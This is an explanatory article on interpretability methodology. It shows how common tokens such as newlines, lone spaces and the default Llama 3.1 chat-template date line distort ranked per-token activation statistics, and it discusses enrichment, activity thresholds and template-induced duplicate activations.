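# How common tokens such as newlines, spaces and dates distort per-token activation statistics in instruction-tuned language models

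## What a per-token activation statistic measures

A per-token activation statistic summarises how strongly one feature inside a language model responds to one token in the model's vocabulary. Interpretability researchers run a body of text through the model, record the feature's value at every position, group the values by token and sort them to produce a table of, for example, the twenty tokens on which the feature is strongest. If the table lists "Golden", "Gate" and "bridge", the feature plausibly relates to the Golden Gate Bridge. In models tuned for conversation, the top rows are often less helpful tokens, such as a double newline, a space or the digits of a year.

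### Tokens, types and occurrences

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number in that list. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Layout is tokenised too, and many vocabularies have separate entries for one newline, two newlines and runs of spaces. The space before a word normally belongs to the word's own token, so "date" with a leading space and "date" without one are different entries. To count such variants as one word, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) stripped the leading-space markers and ignored capitals in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

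A *token type* is one entry in the vocabulary, and an *occurrence* is one appearance of that type in the analysed text. A typical tokeniser splits "no, no, no" into five occurrences of three types: "no" without a leading space once, the comma twice, and "no" with a leading space twice. Each row of a ranked table represents one type but is based on measurements of its occurrences, so the row for the double newline may reflect ten thousand occurrences or only one.

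### What the model holds at each position

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, whose parts Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each token type has its own learned list of numbers, the embedding (4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). At the bottom of the model the token-embedding vector is therefore the same for every double newline. Each layer then adds two things to the vector at position $i$, the output of an attention block and the output of a feed-forward block:

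$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_i^{\,l-1}), \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. It is the vector the model carries at each position, and most of the features in question are directions in that vector's space.

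The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and in these models it is *causal*, meaning that attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$. The vector at a newline can therefore reflect only the newline and the text before it. Elhage and colleagues believed that part of the residual stream is often set aside for information about tokens other than the current one. Apart from rounding, the vectors at two newlines differ only if the text before them differs, and then they can differ greatly. Only the last position of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, which is why *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of instruction-tuned models, takes its measurements there.

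How much a token's identity affects its activation depends on the layer. Cho and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, for features that respond to a single word and its variants, and found 91% of them in the first layer. This is consistent with early vectors mostly encoding which token is present, and attention then adding information from earlier tokens. In a middle layer, where many researchers look, grouping activations by token type accounts for only one of the things that determine them.

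Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of just continuing text. A chat template is the fixed text (role markers, newlines and, in some models, a date line) that software puts around each message before the model processes it.

### Where a feature comes from

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that researchers claim represents something. Its *activation* is its value at one token position. In the simplest case, this is the dot product $h_i \cdot w$, where $h_i$ is the model's activation vector at position $i$ and $w$ is the feature's direction.

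A *linear probe* gets its direction from labelled examples. The researcher trains a classifier that multiplies each vector by $w$ and converts the result to a probability, adjusting $w$ until the probabilities match the labels. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for hundreds of concepts on instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each token gets the label of its whole passage, so a newline in a text about the Golden Gate Bridge counts as a positive example of the bridge.

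A *difference of means* needs no training. One averages the vectors from texts that express the concept, averages those from texts that do not, and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

*From Stories to Features* (2026) builds directions for 1,036 concepts in this way, using pairs of stories about a concept and its opposite. Such averages include formatting tokens unless researchers exclude them. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) computes its emotion directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by averaging only from position 50 onward, to reduce the influence of prompt-format tokens. But its stories are several paragraphs long, so the average still includes any paragraph breaks after position 50.

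A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) uses no labels at all. It is a small network that re-describes each vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. The encoder computes one activation per feature and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_k(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_k \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_k), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_k$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Newer variants define "active" differently. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold.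 A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each position, so a feature can drop to zero because others were stronger.

An SAE yields many exact zeros and no negative values. A raw probe score or a projection on a difference of means can be positive or negative, and zero has no particular meaning until someone chooses a reference point, for instance from the scores on texts without the concept.

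All three methods, in their usual form, also reduce a concept to one number per position. That is often enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model refuses a request. For concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found that flat regions of several dimensions, shifted away from the origin, steered models more reliably than single directions and covered more of the concept. A token table for one direction of such a concept may be accurate but show only part of the concept.

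### Five statistics, and an ambiguous mean

Suppose a token type $t$ occurs $n$ times, and the feature's activations at those occurrences are $a_1, \dots, a_n$. An occurrence is active if its activation exceeds a stated threshold $\theta$, which is usually zero for an SAE.

- Active count: $k = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[a_j > \theta]$
- Firing rate: $r = k/n$
- Mean activation: $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j$
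- Total activation: $S = \sum_j a_j = n\,m$
- Maximum activation: $M = \max_j a_j$

The word "mean" causes trouble. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, average over every occurrence of a token, which is the definition above. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, average a feature's values only over the positions where it is active. Applied to one token type, the active-only version is

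$$m^{+} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\,a_j>\theta} a_j$$

With an SAE and a threshold of zero, $m = r\,m^{+}$. The mean over all occurrences mixes how often the feature fires with how strongly; the active-only mean drops the "how often". (With signed scores the identity fails, because inactive occurrences contribute values of their own.)

A hypothetical example shows how common tokens can distort a ranking. Suppose an SAE feature is thought to represent deadlines, and the text is 500 conversations that all open with the same date line.

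| Token type | Occurrences | Active count | Firing rate | Mean, all | Mean, active only | Total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double newline | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 0.12 | 0.8 | 1,200 | 6 |
| "Jul" | 500 | 500 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| "deadline" | 40 | 36 | 90% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 180 | 9 |
| "late" | 400 | 20 | 5% | 0.4 | 8.0 | 160 | 12 |
| "moratorium" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 |

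"Deadline" best fits the feature's supposed meaning, but it does not rank first in any column. The double newline ranks first by active count and by total activation. "Moratorium", which appears only once, has the highest mean activation. "Late" has the highest maximum and the highest mean over active occurrences, although the feature is inactive on nineteen out of twenty occurrences of the word. A token from the date line ties for the highest firing rate.

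It is also easy to confuse the firing rate with its reverse. The firing rate is the chance that the feature is active, given that the token is $t$. Gerasimov and colleagues compute the reverse, the chance that the token is $t$ given that the feature is active, by dividing the number of the feature's active positions on each vocabulary entry by its total number of active positions. In the example, the double newline accounts for 1,500 of the feature's 2,057 active positions, or 73%, but the feature fires on only 15% of double newlines.

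Any table that uses a threshold should include its value. Templeton and colleagues found that text fitted a feature's label less well when the feature's activation was weaker, and that rounding small activations down to zero can improve the fit. With a threshold of zero, weak activations count as much as strong ones toward the active count and the firing rate. Raising the threshold lowers both, but does not change the total or the mean over all occurrences unless the discarded values are also set to zero.

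### What researchers use the tables for

Per-token activation statistics are most often used to name features. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages from the twenty texts that activated it most, which means they ranked texts by maximum activation. Cho and colleagues took the top twenty activating tokens for each feature and compared them with the explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatically written descriptions. The description contained the top token for 64% of their single-word features, but for only 8% of the rest. Since only 364 features across all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small passed the single-word test, the top token is a poor guide to the published description of nearly every feature in that model. The test also requires a complete word, so a feature devoted to newlines could not have passed it.

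The choice of statistic also matters when researchers pick features. To find features for toxic language, *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) feeds a string of profanities through an SAE and makes two lists of features, one by strongest activation and one by the number of tokens on which each feature is active. It then manually removes features whose descriptions look irrelevant.

A token table can also help check a probe. If a supposed deception probe peaks on commas, something may be wrong. This check is useful even when the probe is accurate. In the AxBench comparison by Wu and colleagues, difference of means and linear probes separated passages with a concept from passages without it at an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.91, so on data like these a direction could score well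 by tracking which words appear. The method of pooling token scores also affects the result. The paper describes a passage's score in one place as the maximum over its tokens and in another as the mean. A single newline with an extreme activation can determine the maximum while barely changing the mean of a long passage.

Finally, researchers use rankings to select inputs for experiments. Ma and colleagues, for example, used mean activation to choose which tokens to insert into other text. An error in the ranking then carries over into the experiment.

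*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined the single strongest token for each of 171 emotion directions in a model without instruction tuning. For 52.6% of the directions, that token had no content of its own. Numerals accounted for 21.1% of all directions, punctuation and symbols for 13.5%, spaces and newlines for 11.7%, and function words such as "the" for 6.4%. In a comparison with 200 random directions, 66.0% of the random directions peaked on such tokens, against 51.5% of the emotion directions. The emotion directions therefore peak on content words more often than chance would predict, but about half still peak on tokens with no evident connection to emotion. Chat templates cannot be the whole explanation, since this model had no chat tuning.

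A newline or a date can lead the table for two reasons, and the table looks the same in both cases. The high rank may be a *frequency artefact*, caused by how often, how rarely or in what fixed context the token occurs rather than by what the feature is supposed to represent. Or the feature may represent what its name suggests even at a newline, because causal attention lets the vector there carry information about the whole paragraph before it.

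## How token frequency decides which tokens lead a ranking

A few token types make up most of any text, while most types rarely occur. This imbalance affects every statistic in a token table, so frequency alone can put a token at the top of a ranking.

### How unequal token counts are

If one sorts the words of a large text from most to least frequent, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its place in the list:

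$$f_r \approx \frac{f_1}{r}$$

According to Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

Token counts remain uneven after tokenisation. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, applied this procedure to film reviews and found that the token counts moved closer to Zipf's law with more merges. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) reports Zipf-like curves for three tokenisation algorithms, up to a limit on vocabulary size.

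Under Zipf's law, the counts of $V$ token types add up to $f_1(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1V)$, where $f_1$ is the count of the most frequent type. For 50,000 types, the sum in brackets is about 11.4. In a text of one million tokens, the most frequent type would then occur about 88,000 times, the hundredth about 880 times and the ten-thousandth about 9 times. More than 80% of the types would occur fewer than ten times, so most rows in a table with one row per type would be based on fewer than ten measurements.

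Real counts depart from the law mainly among the most common and the rarest words, and both departures worsen the distortion. Berman and Stapleton point out that the few most common words occur even more often than the law predicts, and that the rarest words appear exactly once.

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured word frequencies in two web-text corpora. The 2,500 most frequent words covered 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText. Nearly three quarters of those words were the same in both, so the same common words will often lead a ranking even if the corpus changes. Enlarging the vocabulary beyond 24,000 entries does not change this either, because almost every frequent word already has its own token at that size and the added entries are mostly rare.

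### Total activation is count times mean

Since the mean is the total divided by the count, total activation is count times mean:

$$S = n\,m, \qquad \log S = \log n + \log m$$

A common type A therefore ranks above a rare type B on total activation whenever $n_A/n_B$ is larger than $m_B/m_A$. If A occurs a hundred times as often, B ranks higher only if its mean activation is more than a hundred times A's. This rarely happens because the order depends mostly on whichever factor varies more between types on a log scale, and counts range from one to tens of thousands.

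*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) includes a table that illustrates this effect. The table measures how often a correction mechanism between layers is active on each token, rather than a feature's activation, but the arithmetic is the same. The space has a mean of 17.89 over 623 occurrences, the newline 15.58 over 1,289, and the bullet point 14.87 over 3,713. Multiplying each mean by its count gives about 11,100, 20,100 and 55,200, which reverses the order because the counts differ by a factor of six and the means by only a fifth.

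Chung and Kim found the same thing in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each word. In one set of 85-million-parameter models, the version with the largest vocabulary had an average loss of 3.7 on the frequent words and 11.8 on the rarest 20,000, but the frequent words produced 74% of the total loss. That is useful to know when trying to lower the total, but the total is misleading about which words the model predicts worst, and a ranking by total activation has the same weakness.

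### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher has an SAE feature that supposedly represents apology, and runs 2,000 conversations through the model, 1,000,000 token positions in all. The feature is active (above zero) at 1% of positions, and its mean over all positions is 0.012. Four of the token types look like this:

| Token type | Occurrences | Active | Firing rate | Mean | SD | Total |
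|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double newline | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| " sorry" | 400 | 320 | 80% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| "26" (from the date line) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 1,200 |
| a rare name | 2 | 2 | 100% | 6.0 | n/a | 12 |
| *all positions* | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.012 | n/a | 12,000 |

SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance of an activation from the type's mean. It is zero for "26" because every conversation opens with the same text up to the date, so the model computes the same vector there each time. The rare name has only two activations, 2 and 10, which are far too few to estimate its mean reliably.

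Sorting the four types by each statistic gives four different orders:

| Place | Active count | Total activation | Mean activation | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | double newline | double newline | rare name | "26" and rare name (tied) |
| 2 | "26" | " sorry" | " sorry" | |
| 3 | " sorry" | "26" | "26" | " sorry" |
| 4 | rare name | rare name | double newline | double newline |

The identity above explains why the newline leads on total activation. The mean activation on " sorry" is 40 times the newline's, but the newline occurs 125 times as often, so its total is about three times as large. Newlines account for 42% of the feature's total activation in the text, although the feature does not activate on 95% of them.

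Active counts are even less discriminating. If another token type unrelated to apology occurred 50,000 times and the feature fired on it at its background rate of 1%, that token would still have 500 active occurrences, more than the 320 of " sorry".

Maximum activation also favours common types, though less strongly, because each further occurrence is another chance of an extreme value. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over each whole text when they select features, partly to reduce sensitivity to repeated occurrences of the same cue. This works within a text, where a word that appears ten times with the same activation counts no more than a word that appears once. Across a corpus, however, a type with 50,000 occurrences still has far more chances of an extreme value than a type with two.

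### Why means and firing rates favour rare tokens

Dividing by the number of occurrences removes the advantage of common tokens but makes the averages for rare tokens unreliable. An average over only one or two occurrences can be far from the long-run value that it would approach with more data.

The top of a table sorted by firing rate can fill up with tokens that occur only once, even when the feature's firing doesn't depend on the token. Suppose a feature fires at random at 1% of positions, and the text contains 10,000 token types that each occur once. About 100 of those types would show a firing rate of 100% by chance. If each type occurred twice, only about one would. A type with 400 occurrences would almost never reach 100% this way.

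The same chance effect fills the bottom of the table. The other 9,900 token types that occur only once would show a firing rate of zero, but readers usually look only at the top, so they see the types that fired by chance.

Some published rankings guard against this with a minimum count. Ma and colleagues rank single tokens by their mean over all occurrences. They also rank pairs and triples of adjacent tokens, but include only pairs that appear at least three times and triples that appear at least twice. Applying the triples' minimum of two to single tokens would not have excluded the rare name in the example.

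Rare tokens rank high partly by chance and partly because they differ in kind from common ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that rare tokens tend to be longer and more often capitalised, since many of them are proper nouns. A feature that responds weakly to names in general could therefore have many rare types near the top of its table, and a researcher might read meaning into the particular names that happened to be there.

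To isolate the effect of frequency, Bayat Makou and colleagues restricted their main task to lowercase words, matched word lengths, and sorted the vocabulary into bands within which the most common token is about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Frequency bands could also help with token tables. If " sorry" were ranked only against types with a few hundred occurrences, the ranking would exclude both the newline and the rare name. It would also exclude "26", but only because that type happens to occur five times as often as " sorry". Their main result also suggests caution in interpreting differences between frequency bands. The sub-networks they extracted for copying common and rare tokens had visibly different connections, yet the connections specific to one band also worked on the others, and they found no reliable evidence that the model used different computations for different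 bands.

### Enrichment

A common correction compares each type's firing rate with the rate over the whole text. If $k$ of a type's $n$ occurrences are active, and $K$ of all $N$ positions are, its *enrichment* is

$$E = \frac{k/n}{K/N} = \frac{k/K}{n/N}$$

The two fractions are equal. The left one is the feature's firing rate on the type relative to its average rate, and the right one is the type's share of the active positions relative to its share of all positions. An enrichment of 1 means that the feature fires on the type at its average rate.

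In the constructed example the overall rate is 1%, so the enrichments are:

- double newline: 5% / 1% = 5
- " sorry": 80% / 1% = 80
- "26": 100% / 1% = 100
- rare name: 100% / 1% = 100

The newline no longer benefits from being common. It accounts for a quarter of the feature's active positions but only 5% of the text, so the feature is active on it five times as often as average. That ratio is still above 1 and may reflect a real association. The token " sorry" now ranks far above the newline, as it should for an apology feature, but the date token and the rare name rank above " sorry".

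Enrichment and firing rate always rank the types of a single feature identically, because $K/N$ is the same for every row and dividing by it cannot change the order. Enrichment therefore has the same weakness with rare types as the firing rate. It does add a reference point, showing for example that a firing rate of 5% is high when the average is 1%.

Enrichment also cannot exceed $N/K$, which is 100 here, and every type that fires at all of its occurrences ties at that value. The maximum is higher for features that are active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features that reappear when training is repeated from a different random start were active at 0.44% of positions on average, compared with 0.18% for features that do not reappear. The maximums at those rates would be about 227 and 556, so an enrichment of 200 would be close to the maximum for a feature at the first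 rate and well below it for one at the second.

Enrichment counts how often a token is active but ignores how strongly, so the date token's steady 0.6 counts as much as the average of 5.0 that " sorry" reaches when it is active. Dividing each token's mean activation by the overall mean of 0.012 takes strength into account, and gives about 8 for the newline, 50 for "26", 333 for " sorry" and 500 for the rare name. This moves the date below " sorry" but leaves the rare name in first place. The method works only for activations that cannot be negative, because the overall mean of a raw probe score may be close to zero or below it, which makes the ratio meaningless.

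Grouping token types into categories reduces the problem of rare ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides how often features are active on a category, such as nouns, punctuation, or adjectives and adverbs, by how often the category occurs, so that nouns do not score highly just for being common. Because each category has many occurrences, no single odd one can decide its score. However, a table by category can show that a feature is disproportionately active on punctuation, but not whether this comes from commas or from one particular delimiter.

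### Real counts from a training experiment

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) publishes the counts needed to do this calculation on real text. It counts training positions that a selection rule excluded, rather than activations. A small model was learning from a larger one, token by token, and the rule left out the roughly 5% of positions where earlier specialised training had most reduced the probability the larger model gave the token. In the arithmetic, "excluded" takes the place of "active".

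The overall exclusion rate was 4.988%. Three token types compare as follows:

| Token type | Excluded | Occurrences | Exclusion rate | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker that opens a tool call | 128 | 669 | 19.1% | 3.8 |
| "need" | 104 | 2,967 | 3.5% | 0.7 |
| " check" | 99 | 425 | 23.3% | 4.7 |

The rule excluded "need" more times than " check" in total, but it excluded " check" at almost five times the average token's rate and "need" at a below-average rate. Ranking tokens by raw count would therefore give the false impression that the rule targets "need".

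The same happens with categories. Ordinary reasoning text (everything outside the tool calls) made up 98.19% of the excluded positions, but it also made up 90.08% of all positions, so its enrichment was only 1.09.

High enrichment also did not show which tokens mattered for the trained model's performance. The marker that opens tool calls was strongly enriched among the positions that Kong and colleagues' selection rule excluded from the training signal. But when they excluded only the opening and closing markers, the small model scored 4.9% on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, compared with 29.9% when they applied the full rule.

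### What the activity threshold changes

Enrichment, like the active count and the firing rate, depends on the activity threshold. In the constructed example, the threshold of zero lets the date token do so well, since an activation of 0.6 counts as fully active.

Suppose the researcher raises the threshold to 1 and, for simplicity, that no other activation in the text lies between 0 and 1. All 2,000 occurrences of "26" become inactive at once because they have the same value, so its firing rate drops from 100% to zero. A type with varied activations would lose its active occurrences gradually as the threshold rose, but when all of a type's activations are equal, its occurrences are either all active or all inactive at any threshold.

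The other rows change too, although none of their own activations crossed the threshold. With 2,000 fewer active positions, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, so every remaining enrichment rises by a quarter: the newline's to 6.25, that of " sorry" to 100 and the rare name's to 125. Because a token's enrichment depends partly on the rest of the text, two tables are comparable only if they use the same threshold on the same material.

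Lowering the threshold narrows the range of possible enrichments. If a raw probe score exceeds zero at half of all positions, for example, a threshold of zero limits every token type's enrichment to at most 2, however specific the probe is. A higher threshold that only a small percentage of positions exceed allows larger enrichments, which makes it easier to tell types apart.

Published thresholds vary and do not transfer from one SAE to another because their activation scales differ. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 1.6828 for an SAE with 2 million features, and draws most of its test features from those that fire at least 20 times in a scan of 16 million tokens. For a feature that fires exactly 20 times, enrichment can be at most 800,000, and a token type that occurs once in the scan reaches that maximum if the feature fires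 on it. The paper also plots the threshold as a fraction of each feature's highest activation in the corpus. This fraction is larger for features with lower peaks, so the same threshold can be stricter for them.

Raising the threshold removed "26" from the example only because its activation was weak. If the constant had been 6.0 instead of 0.6, a threshold high enough to exclude the date would probably also have excluded most occurrences of " sorry".

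## How chat templates put the same newlines, spaces and dates into every conversation

In the apology example, the date token "26" had exactly the same activation at all 2,000 occurrences. Real chat templates produce repeated activations like these because they put the same opening text before every conversation. The effect is easy to see in Llama 3.1 Instruct, one of Meta's open models, because its template's opening text includes a date.

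### The Llama 3.1 template, token by token

Meta supplies the template as a short program that turns a list of messages into one string. *Fix Llama 3.1 Chat Template to Properly Handle add_generation_prompt*, a discussion thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, reproduces the whole program for Llama 3.1, with one proposed change to the marker that ends a turn. For a conversation with one user message and no system message (the instructions that a developer can place before a conversation), the original program produces this text:

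| Part of the text | Pieces, in order | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | begin-of-text marker | 1 |
| System header | header-start marker, "system", header-end marker, double newline | 4 |
| Knowledge cutoff | "Cutting", " Knowledge", " Date", ":", " December", lone space, "202", "3", newline | 9 |
| Date line | "Today", " Date", ":", lone space, "26", " Jul", lone space, "202", "4", double newline | 10 |
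| End of system turn | end-of-turn marker | 1 |
| User header | header-start marker, "user", header-end marker, double newline | 4 |
| User's message | whatever the user wrote | varies |
| End of user turn | end-of-turn marker | 1 |
| Assistant header | header-start marker, "assistant", header-end marker, double newline | 4 |

The template puts 29 pieces of text before the user's first word. The tokeniser first cuts text into pieces with a fixed pattern, which PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* page shows in full, and then applies byte-pair encoding inside each piece. This may split a piece such as "Cutting" further, so 29 is the minimum number of tokens.

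This pattern attaches a preceding space to a word but never to a number, so a single space becomes a separate token mainly before numbers. When a lone space ranks high for Llama 3.1, the row mostly covers positions just before a number. Because of causal attention, the vector at such a position cannot reflect which number follows.

The pattern also splits digits into groups of at most three, starting from the left, so "2024" becomes "202" and "4", and every year of the 2020s starts with the same token. *IGC* (2025), a paper on arithmetic in language models, found that Llama 3.1 8B consistently splits numbers this way. The date line produces two lone spaces, three number tokens and a double newline. The date and cutoff lines together add three lone spaces and five number tokens to each conversation.

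The counts in the table depend on the tokeniser. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama versions and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, whereas newer Llama versions have a token for each number of one to three digits. With a single-digit tokeniser, the same two lines would contain five "2" tokens, or 10,000 in 2,000 conversations.

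Researchers sometimes try to remove the template by dropping all special tokens, the reserved vocabulary entries that serve as markers, but this removes only six of the template's 29 pieces. The other 23 are ordinary vocabulary entries. Raschka's reimplementation of the Llama tokeniser, *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*, assigns reserved numbers from 128000 upward to the markers, but encodes the role names and the double newline after each header as ordinary text. A table in *Breaking the Block* (2025) likewise gives "user" the number 882 and "assistant" 78191, both below the reserved range.

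### Where "26 Jul 2024" comes from

The Llama 3.1 chat template sets the date to "26 Jul 2024" unless the caller supplies another. SambaNova's *Chat templates* page quotes the same default from the configuration file of the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model. The template always adds the system header, the cutoff line and the date line, even when there is no system message. A system message, if present, goes after the date line.

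In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a thread about a later Llama model, rstaruch passed in the system message "You are helpful assistant" and got back a string with two date lines before the message. A Meta representative replied that this was intended and matched Llama 3.1, except that the newer model used the current date automatically. Another user then reported still getting 26 July in November. Both can be true, because a later Llama template gets the current date from the surrounding software if a function for it is available, and otherwise uses "26 Jul 2024".

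Not every Llama 3.1 prompt contains this date. The example on Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation page has "23 July 2024", and some of the page's tool-use examples have no date at all. A researcher who builds prompts by hand from that page will see "23" and " July" where the template produces "26" and " Jul". In the thread *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared two versions of the tokeniser files and found that only the newer one inserted the two lines. Two analyses of the same model can therefore start with different text only because the researchers downloaded these files at different times.

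### Why identical opening text gives identical activations

Suppose two conversations, A and B, have the same first $p$ tokens. At the bottom of the model, their vectors at each of those positions are equal, because the embedding depends only on the token type. Now suppose that the vectors are equal after layer $l-1$. In layer $l$, attention at position $i \le p$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$, where A and B agree, and the feed-forward block uses only the vector at position $i$. Both blocks therefore add the same thing in both conversations, and the vectors remain equal:

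$$x_j^{\,l-1}(A) = x_j^{\,l-1}(B)\ \text{for all } j \le i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x_i^{\,l}(A) = x_i^{\,l}(B)$$

The same step applies at each layer, so the two conversations have the same vectors at the first $p$ positions in every layer. A feature that depends only on the vector at a position therefore has the same activation there in both conversations, apart from rounding. With the default Llama 3.1 template, the shared opening includes all 29 pieces, through the double newline after the user header.

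Two thousand occurrences of "26" in the date line are thus one measurement copied 2,000 times. If "26" occurs nowhere else in the text, the feature's total activation on "26" grows with each conversation added, although the added conversations contain no new information about how the feature responds to it. A standard error computed over the copies therefore does not measure precision.

The double newline is harder to judge because it occurs three times in the shared opening as well as in ordinary text. The apology example had 50,000 double newlines, of which 2,500 were active. If those 2,000 conversations had used the Llama template, 6,000 of the newlines would have been in the shared opening. If the feature fired at just one of those three places in every conversation, such as after the user header, that place would account for 2,000 of the 2,500 active newlines. The row would still show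 a firing rate of 5%, which looks like an occasional response to paragraph breaks.

Something similar probably happened in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. The study generated answers to 100 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, then averaged the corrections between layers for each token type that occurred at least 20 times. The tokens with the highest averages included "202", "Jul", "26", "Today", "Date", "user" and "assistant". The paper describes the counts as covering the answers, but the template was very likely included too, because answers about science or philosophy would hardly contain "Jul", "26" and "Today" twenty times each, and the begin-of-text marker also appears in the results.

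The paper's explanation is that dates, numbers and punctuation need more context to interpret. That may be right, but the date line supports it only weakly, because "Jul" there is the same token in the same context, measured up to 100 times. Its high average could be accurate for that position and wrong for "Jul" elsewhere. The date line's early position doesn't explain the high average either. In the study, corrections rose by about one per 1,000 tokens of context, so a line within the first few dozen tokens should have had fewer.

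### Template tokens after the user's message

Once the user's message begins, activations are no longer guaranteed to be the same in every conversation. The end-of-turn marker after the message and the assistant header are always the same tokens, but attention at those positions can draw on what the user wrote, so their vectors vary between conversations. In the default layout, the first three double newlines have constant activations and the fourth does not. The end-of-turn marker after the date line also has constant activations, while the one after the user's message varies. A token table combines the constant and varying occurrences of each token in a single row.

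In longer conversations, activations also vary at every later header, including those of later user turns, because only the first user header comes before all the user's words. Sorting template tokens by role is therefore not enough to find the ones with constant activations. A researcher also needs to record whether each occurrence comes before or after the first point where the conversations differ.

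Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library that many researchers use to run open models, adds the final assistant header to the end of a prompt only if the caller requests it, according to its documentation. A participant in the Llama template thread noted that the library omits the header by default. An analysis of bare prompts with the default setting would therefore include the constant newlines of the opening but omit the varying one from which the model would start its answer.

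### What breaks the identity

Several things can make the activations of the opening differ between conversations:

- A changing date affects only what comes after it. The cutoff line and the words "Today Date:" keep their activations, as does the lone space before the day. From the day onward, each date has its own values, so a log processed over 30 days contains 30 measurements of the "202" in the current year, however many conversations it holds.
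- A system message that varies leaves the Llama date line unchanged, because it comes after that line. The end-of-turn marker and the user header then vary. Tool settings have a wider effect, since the program inserts the line "Environment: ipython" directly after the system header, before both dates.
- Padding tokens fill up shorter texts so that the model can process several at once. If the software places them at the front and fails to exclude them from attention, the activations of the template depend on the longest text in the batch.
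- Truncation is harmless if it removes the end of a conversation. Removing the beginning cuts off some or all of the shared opening. Joining conversations and slicing them into blocks of fixed length can put one conversation's text in front of the next one's template.
- Some features do not depend on one position alone. The BatchTopK method, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used to compare a base model with its chat version, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch during training. A date token could then be active in one batch and inactive in another. At inference the method uses a fixed threshold instead, which restores the identity.

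Rounding also produces small differences, because hardware may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. These differences rarely matter unless an activation is almost exactly at the threshold. If the standard deviation of activations on "26" in the date line is well above rounding error, one of the causes in the list is probably responsible.

### Other templates, plain text and web text

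Gemma models have a much shorter opening. The format in Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* has no date or system turn, so only a begin-of-text marker, a start-of-turn marker, "user" and one newline come before the user's first word. Gemma 4 introduced different markers and a system role, but the example in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* still has no date. A newline can therefore rank high in a Gemma table because of the template, but "26" or "Jul" must come from the conversations themselves or from a system prompt the researcher added.

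A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, normally gets plain text. In Meta's documented format for Llama 3.1, the text directly follows a begin-of-text marker, so only the marker's activation is the same in every document. The token "26" occurs in ages, prices and many dates, and its activations vary with the words before it.

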